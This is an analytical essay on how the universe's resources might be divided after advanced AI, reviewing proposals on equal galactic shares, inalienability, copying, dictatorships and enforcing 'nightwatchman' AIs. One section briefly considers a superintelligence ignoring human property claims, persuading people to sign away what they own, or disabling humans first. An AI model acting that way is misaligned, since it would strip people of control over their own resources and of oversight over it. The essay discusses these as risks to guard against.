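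The remaining option is to rely on the parties who care about those left out. Habryka took this position in the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, arguing that people's own values already include their concern for others. This avoids having to guess what a hen would want with a share of the resources, but it makes hens' protection depend on the bargaining position of the people who care about them. Suppose ten of the hundred people want the hens to live well and the other ninety want to farm them. The ten may have to give up part of their tenth of the resources to get the ninety to stop. The ninety would then gain resources because they had wanted to harm the hens. A being that no party cared about, such as a digital mind that everyone wrongly thought was unconscious, would get no protection.

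### The case for counting only living humans

These difficulties make a short list of parties attractive. Equal weight for every living human is simple, and Habryka argued that negotiators would most naturally settle on it. It also avoids the need to extrapolate what animals would want. Nobody knows what a hen, for example, would want if she knew more and had reflected longer, or whether she would still be a hen after those changes.

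Another argument is that wrongly excluding a being may be easier to correct than wrongly including one. If living people come to think that animals or digital minds deserve a share, they can give them one, but a party that already has a share can use it to resist losing it. Designers who aren't sure which digital minds are conscious might therefore start with humans and extend the list later.

But this relies on the people with seats to correct a mistake that benefits them. Slave owners were slow to recognize that slaves had interests, and owners of digital workers might be no quicker. The rule also has some strange results, such as giving full weight to a baby born the day before the agreement and none to one born the day after. Holding back resources for later rounds would help babies born after the agreement, but it would not help hens.

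In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that an exclusive focus on humans and other earthly beings may be objectionable and unwise. He thinks the cosmos probably contains beings far more powerful than us, such as advanced civilisations or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it, and that they may have norms of their own. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who want the window open. Someone strong enough to close it may still have a moral reason to leave it open.

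Bostrom mentions several conceivable ways to weigh everyone, including one vote per person, per country, per civilisation or per joule of free energy. He thinks we shouldn't just pick the one we find fairest and insist on it. His advice is hard to act on, because nobody knows whether other civilisations exist or what they want. At most it supports keeping some resources uncommitted until people know more, which Bostrom also suggests.

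### Rules for life inside a share

Leaving beings out of the agreement matters most when a party can create or rule over them. If people divide the reachable resources, nearly everyone who ever lives may be born in territory somebody else already owns.

The rules in *AI 2040* ban slavery and torture everywhere, but a critic in the online discussion calls such laws poorly defined and far from sufficient. The scenario's supplement on space governance accepts that even advanced AI might have to think hard about exactly where the limits lie. Someone would have to decide which experiences are bad in themselves, and whether a bad experience is acceptable if a very good life requires it. This exception seems sensible for childbirth or marathon training, but a cruel owner could claim it for almost anything.

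Another commenter raises the problem of mindcrime, harming minds that exist only inside a computer's calculations. A machine predicting how a prisoner would react to pain might simulate the prisoner in such detail that the simulation suffered. An inspector looking for torture chambers would see only a computer making predictions. The commenter thinks the supplement barely covers mindcrime.

The participant who suggested a right to leave thinks a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define, but the two protections depend on each other. An owner who wants worshippers could create beings who adore him and would never choose to leave. Nobody would be holding them by force, so neither the ban on slavery nor the right to leave would clearly apply.

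In the comments on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the critic argues that forcing one's offspring to share one's values could violate the universal rights described in the scenario's epilogue. A rule against this would cover an owner who rewired his children's brains. But all parents shape their children's values, and a designer of minds has to give them some values. The rule would therefore need a test for how much influence is too much, and nobody in the discussion offers one.

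Using the right to leave also takes resources. The nearest territory under different rules might be another galaxy, millions of light-years away. A person who owned nothing would need a ship or a transmitter, and someone willing to take them in. The right would be worth much more if everyone born in a share also received some of its resources. Owners would then lose resources with each new person they created, and those who wanted large numbers of followers would presumably object.

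Forethought proposes a shorter list of rules, with an AI in every settled star system to enforce them. Residents would have to respect other people's property, avoid anything that could destroy the universe, and not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they wished. Forethought thinks that across billions of galaxies, some star systems would go badly wrong even if each one was very unlikely to, and neighbours might not be able to intervene.

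This short list would prevent the worst outcomes but leave plenty of room for tyranny, since a government could imprison its critics without causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought keeps the list short because a long code that was hard to change could block moral progress forever. The enforcers would need a good deal of surveillance and overwhelming power, so Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that they would enforce nothing beyond the list.

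### Dictatorships with galaxies

If every person receives an equal share, a dictator gets about two galaxies, like everyone else. The danger from dictators is greater when governments divide the universe. One critic of deals between the United States and China imagines that China receives a share proportional to its population and may do as it likes there. A dictator could then have arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. The critic thinks this would be wrong even if those people had lives worth living.

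The number is speculative, but the objection would still be serious with far fewer people. On Earth, dictators eventually die, and people sometimes overthrow them or escape. Inside a share, an immortal ruler with loyal machines might face none of these limits. If other powers had promised to respect the agreement, they would also have a reason not to help the people inside.

*Introducing Plan A* describes an arrangement that might reduce this danger but could also make it worse. Once people are very confident that AI systems are aligned, the systems take final control of things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders, including China's paramount leader, continue to make day-to-day decisions. The AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup, which would help stop a general from seizing power. But if the AI also refused to help anyone remove an existing ruler by force,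 it could keep a dictator in office.

Equal shares for individuals don't fully solve the problem either, because a government could take its citizens' shares or control how citizens use them. A commenter on *AI 2040* objects that the scenario treats China as a single party with a single interest. The treaty would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer, but it would reduce the power of the leaders who have to sign it. The reply is that without a treaty those leaders would probably lose the race to the United States, and could then lose their power or even their lives. They therefore have a reason to sign some agreement, but they would still prefer one that left them in charge of their citizens' galaxies.

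Excluding today's autocracies wouldn't remove the danger. *How to make the future better* warns that democracies could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. It suggests trying to prevent any single country from dominating, for example by having several countries develop advanced AI together. That would make a worldwide dictatorship less likely, but each country might still rule its own part of the universe as it pleased.

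The critic who worries about giving autocrats a share concedes that a dictator might not use the resources to do much harm, and that it is hard to avoid permanent dictatorships without causing something worse. Refusing China any share would give it a reason to race. The other parties could instead make each government's share conditional on free elections or a right to leave. A government that expected to lose power under those conditions would want something in return. Under Nash's rule, the parties who cared about its future subjects would have to give up some of their own resources in exchange for those subjects' freedom.

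## Whether equal shares stay equal after trade, copying and conquest

An equal division of the reachable resources may not stay equal for long. Owners can sell their shares, people who copy themselves can claim extra ones, and somebody stronger can take other people's shares by force.

### Selling a galaxy

*AI 2040* lets people sell their claims on space for assets on Earth. The July 2026 post criticising its epilogue compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The government gave ordinary citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control.

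The comparison is only partly fair. Many Russians were poor and needed the money, whereas the citizen's dividend in the scenario means that hardly anyone would have to sell a galaxy to buy food. But Russians knew what a factory was for, while many people may see no use for a galaxy. In another online discussion, a commenter asked why anyone would want one, and said they didn't even want a very big house. People who feel that way might sell their galaxies for very little.

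A rough estimate from early 2026 puts the price of an average galaxy between $250 and $25,000. It starts from about $500 trillion of assets in the world and 20 billion reachable galaxies. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would cost

$500 trillion ÷ 20 billion = $25,000.

The lower figure is 1% of this. The estimate's author thinks that if galaxies sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. This is a weak basis for a minimum price, because buyers who feared losing their galaxies would offer less for them.

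Both figures refer to money put into the stock market today, so they assume an investor can keep the same fraction of the world's wealth until the auction. Commenters doubted this. One argued that wealth tends to pass from its owners to the people who manage it. Another expected today's capital to lose most of its bargaining power once machines can build almost anything.

If the estimate is right, a person with two galaxies could sell them for $500 to $50,000 in today's money, and someone with a billion dollars could buy 40,000 to 4 million galaxies. At the lowest price, all 20 billion galaxies would cost $5 trillion. Purchases on that scale would drive the price up, but a few rich buyers could still end up with most of space if other people didn't care about it.

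The critic objects to this because energy could keep a mind running for longer. Poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague now, but some die because they have no home or can't get medicine, and the critic expects a milder version of this to continue. The argument is strongest for resources near Earth. By the time a probe reaches some of the most distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe will have put Earth out of reach. The probe could send nothing back, so those galaxies could lengthen the lives only of those who go there.

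### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic's main remedy is to make shares inalienable, so that owners can't sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Some existing laws work this way. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, and many countries ban the sale of organs.

A ban on trade prevents exchanges that benefit both sides, even when everyone is equally rich. Chloe and Dev, for example, both did better by buying the stars they preferred than they would have by each keeping half of every kind. A ban would also stop people who want only the Milky Way from trading distant galaxies to people who want as much matter as possible.

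The critic answers that the law already forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. That precedent supports protecting whatever a person needs to stay alive, but it is a poor reason to stop two people from swapping distant galaxies. A ban on such trades would also be hard to enforce, because an owner could promise a buyer everything a galaxy produces for the next billion years, which would amount to selling it.

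*In Defense of ASI Socialism* (Guthmann, 2026) deals with the rich buyers instead. It proposes that the state take long-term control of capital away from everyone just before artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, then hand that control to the ASI with instructions to give people good and roughly equal lives. Guthmann thinks everybody would live very well even if this system were 1% as productive as capitalism.

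Guthmann compares people in this arrangement to gorillas in a zoo, where the keepers don't give extra bananas to the strongest gorilla. But gorillas have no say in how the keepers run the zoo. One commenter calls the proposal enlightened despotism by a ruler nobody can challenge, and Guthmann accepts that the plan is half-baked.

A different commenter on Guthmann's essay points to a less drastic fix. An equal split would give each person, very roughly, a star in the Milky Way, a galaxy, and an Earth-sized piece of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. The commenter would let people sell the three separately, so those who care most about the distant future could buy most of the stars and galaxies. A rule could then ban sales of only the swarm piece. This would keep most of the gains from trade and protect the resources most likely to extend a life, though it would still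 let a few people own most of the universe.

Wealth could also stay unequal, or become more so, even if selling galaxies were banned. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that relative wealth will freeze, because if AI does all the work and gives everybody equally good investment advice, every fortune grows at the same rate. *Dos Capital* lists the assumptions behind a worse forecast, in which richer people find better investments and inequality grows without limit. If two people start with equal wealth and one earns 6% a year while the other earns 5%, the first has 2.6 times as much as the second after a century and 6.7 times as much after two.

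### Copies and children

If a later round gives a share to everyone alive at the time, people have a reason to copy themselves beforehand. If one of ten billion people made ten billion digital copies of themselves before the next round, the copies would receive half of everything.

The critic suggests counting all copies of a person as one person. This rule seems fair at first, since each copy remembers deciding to split and has little reason to complain about getting part of a share. The rule becomes harder to defend after a few centuries, when the copies have different friends, beliefs and plans. People could also get around it by altering each copy until it counted as someone new, or by raising enormous numbers of children who shared their aims.

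Countries have faced a simpler version of this problem. Foresight Institute's *Space Development* describes an international conference that divided radio frequencies by giving each nation one slot. Small nations received far more than they needed and could sell the rest, so the result depended on who was entitled to an equal share. Counting people instead of nations would help only if nobody could increase the number of people during the count.

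Designers could give shares only to people who were alive on some date before copying became possible. Nobody could then gain shares by multiplying, but anyone born later would depend on gifts and inheritance. Shares would also stop being equal per person. If one owner split two galaxies equally among a million digital children and another left two to an only child, the only child would have a million times as much as each of the others.

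In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib consider how to stop the same trick in elections. Possible remedies include denying votes to AIs that only serve a particular human, capping the total vote of all AIs, and requiring some random variation in the values of new AIs.

Random variation among copies would also work for shares, because people would have less reason to copy themselves to gain resources for their own cause if many of the copies might support a different one. A cap is harder to justify if the AIs are conscious and have lives of their own, because each one's share would shrink whenever somebody else created more AIs.

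### Dividing once or in stages

Copying helps someone claim more only if there is a later round to claim from, which is a reason to divide everything at once. But a single division makes every mistake permanent. *AI 2040* considers a staged release that would leave 70% of the resources unclaimed after a thousand years. People could still use space in the meantime, since the first round alone would release about two billion galaxies.

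The critic would release resources by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and adding another 1,000 light-years in each later round. This schedule needs some adjustment because the nearest other large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so most rounds between the Milky Way and that galaxy would have almost nothing to give out. The critic also admits that people could use their early holdings to improve their own minds, which would give them an advantage if later rounds were competitions.

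Temporary terms may make a deal easier to reach. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them, and gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join because these were temporary. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the agreements came into force four years after that.

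But Intelsat's members renegotiated after five years and could still refuse to cooperate if they disliked the new terms. People waiting a thousand years for their share would have much less leverage. Staged release works best if the early rounds are small and equal, so nobody becomes powerful enough to cancel the later ones.

### Whether anyone will respect the claims

*On owning galaxies* argues that none of this matters, because property depends on somebody powerful enough to enforce it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because the Aztecs couldn't stop them. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, and might ignore human contracts as people ignore a dog's claim to the trees it has marked. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but humans wouldn't be parties to that agreement. Even an AI that honoured contracts could persuade people to sign away everything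 they own.

The post adds that an AI that did care about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it appeared. This is a reason to doubt that shares in an AI company will turn into ownership of galaxies, but it is not an objection to an equal division, which a benevolent AI might well choose.

Some readers of the post were more hopeful about the law. One expected that, if people survived at all, companies might have built AI that behaves like a good employee, following its published instructions and obeying the law. Today's legal system could then continue. Another pointed out that the instructions come from executives and officials, and that ordinary shareholders have no direct influence over them. Eight billion people who each had a claim to two galaxies would have no direct influence either.

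Another reader defends property with an argument from biology. John Maynard Smith studied contests in which two animals want the same thing. Suppose a prize is worth 10, and a fight between equals gives each an even chance of winning it or suffering an injury worth −20. A fight is worth −5 to each on average. If neither animal fights, they split the prize and get 5 each. Now suppose most animals follow a rule that the owner fights and the newcomer gives way, and each animal is the owner half the time.

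| What an animal does | As owner | As newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always fights | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Never fights | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

No animal gains by breaking the rule, so respect for ownership can last without outside enforcement. But this depends on the two sides being roughly evenly matched. An animal that always won and never got hurt would receive 10 every time it fought, and a superintelligence facing a human owner is closer to that position.

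The reader argues that the rule could protect weak owners indirectly. Large companies usually respect ordinary people's property, partly because they rely on the same courts in disputes with each other. An AI that seized human property might likewise make other AIs fear for their own. This would help protect humans if they shared a legal system with the AIs, but not if the AIs had built their own.

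*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs private-law rights. It argues that without them, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, whatever the other does. With these rights, an AI could trade, and would have a reason to keep the peace for as long as humans had something it wanted to buy. After that, people would need some other protection.

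Someone might also take space before anyone divides it. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims of sovereignty over other planets. But *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that the American president has proclaimed a right for US citizens to settle the solar system under US law.

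### An enforcing AI on every probe

Even if AI respects human claims, owners may not respect each other's, and a distant court can't punish them in time. Forethought would therefore send its enforcing AI, which it calls a nightwatchman, along with the settlers. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people, property and contracts. The plan would work roughly like this:

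1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent nightwatchman.
2. To stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony, the nightwatchman may have to monitor large factories and any new superintelligence.
3. It lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself.
4. It accepts changes to its short code of rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote.

The plan has advantages even if every star system can defend itself. Without rules, settlers might race to claim new stars and burn much of the energy they find to make their probes slightly faster. Some might also find a way to destroy everything within reach. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Toby Ord's calculation that 100 billion settled systems would accumulate 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing such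 a disaster, the total chance would be about 10% per century.

A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run happy minds that Andy values, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. An enforcer in Andromeda could check what Andy's computers were doing.

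Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. Making the code easy to change would reduce the danger of locking in a bad one but also make it easier to corrupt. Some people would find a future under constant surveillance less worth having. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but then nobody could stop an owner from torturing the inhabitants.

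Another danger is that every nightwatchman might have the same flaw. Using different designs reduces this risk but makes it more likely that at least one nightwatchman is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With a hundred designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to be flawed, but there is a 63% chance that at least one is. That could be disastrous for every colony if a single colony could destroy the rest.

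The plan also does nothing to make shares equal. If a few buyers already owned most galaxies when the probes left, the nightwatchmen would protect those holdings as reliably as equal ones. So the rules on sale and copying would have to be in place before the probes left.

### Relying on ordinary liberal institutions

Goldstein and Salib doubt that space needs to be divided equally. They argue that markets move resources to the people who can make the most use of them, whoever owned them first. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource also encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful. They would prefer clear, medium-sized private claims, even if whoever arrived first got to keep them.

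They also think very small shares are wasteful, because anyone with a large project has to buy from many owners, each of whom can hold out for more money. This worry is reasonable for the solar system, where ten billion people might own pieces of one swarm. It is much less convincing for a person who owns two galaxies, with about 200 billion stars.

The history of oil is limited evidence too, because people replaced some uses of oil with other sources of energy, but energy and matter in general have no obvious substitute. Markets also measure usefulness by what buyers can pay, so they might put every galaxy to productive use and still leave nearly all of them with people who were rich at the start.

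Goldstein and Salib have a good answer to the claim that trade will stop once everyone wants as much as possible. One civilisation could specialise in faster probes and another in better computers. By trading, both could reach or use more than either could alone, because every year of delay puts some galaxies out of reach. So even if selling galaxies is banned, people should still be free to trade inventions and services.

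Their case for democracy is more relevant to a one-time division. Voters only need to notice when things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge; they don't need to know the best policy in advance. Being able to remove rulers matters more if people are very unsure which policies will work, or if bad rulers might live forever. An irreversible division of the universe gives up this protection when people know least about what they are dividing.

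Taxes could achieve much of what inalienable shares would, because people could sell what they liked and still receive an income from space. Suppose that, after years of free trade, one person in a hundred owns 90% of what the galaxies produce and the other 99 split the rest equally. A 50% tax, paid out equally to all hundred, would raise each of the 99 from 0.10% of the total to 0.55% and leave the richest person with 45.5%.

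But wealthy owners can spend money to get taxes repealed, and they might have little reason to fear a revolt once machines did the policing. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons may make ordinary citizens more dangerous to rulers, and that poor AIs may want redistribution too. Neither possibility is very comforting. A government on Earth also can't tax a galaxy that it can no longer reach. Designers would have to write the tax into the nightwatchmen's code before the probes left, and for the most distant galaxies, people could again make that decision only once.
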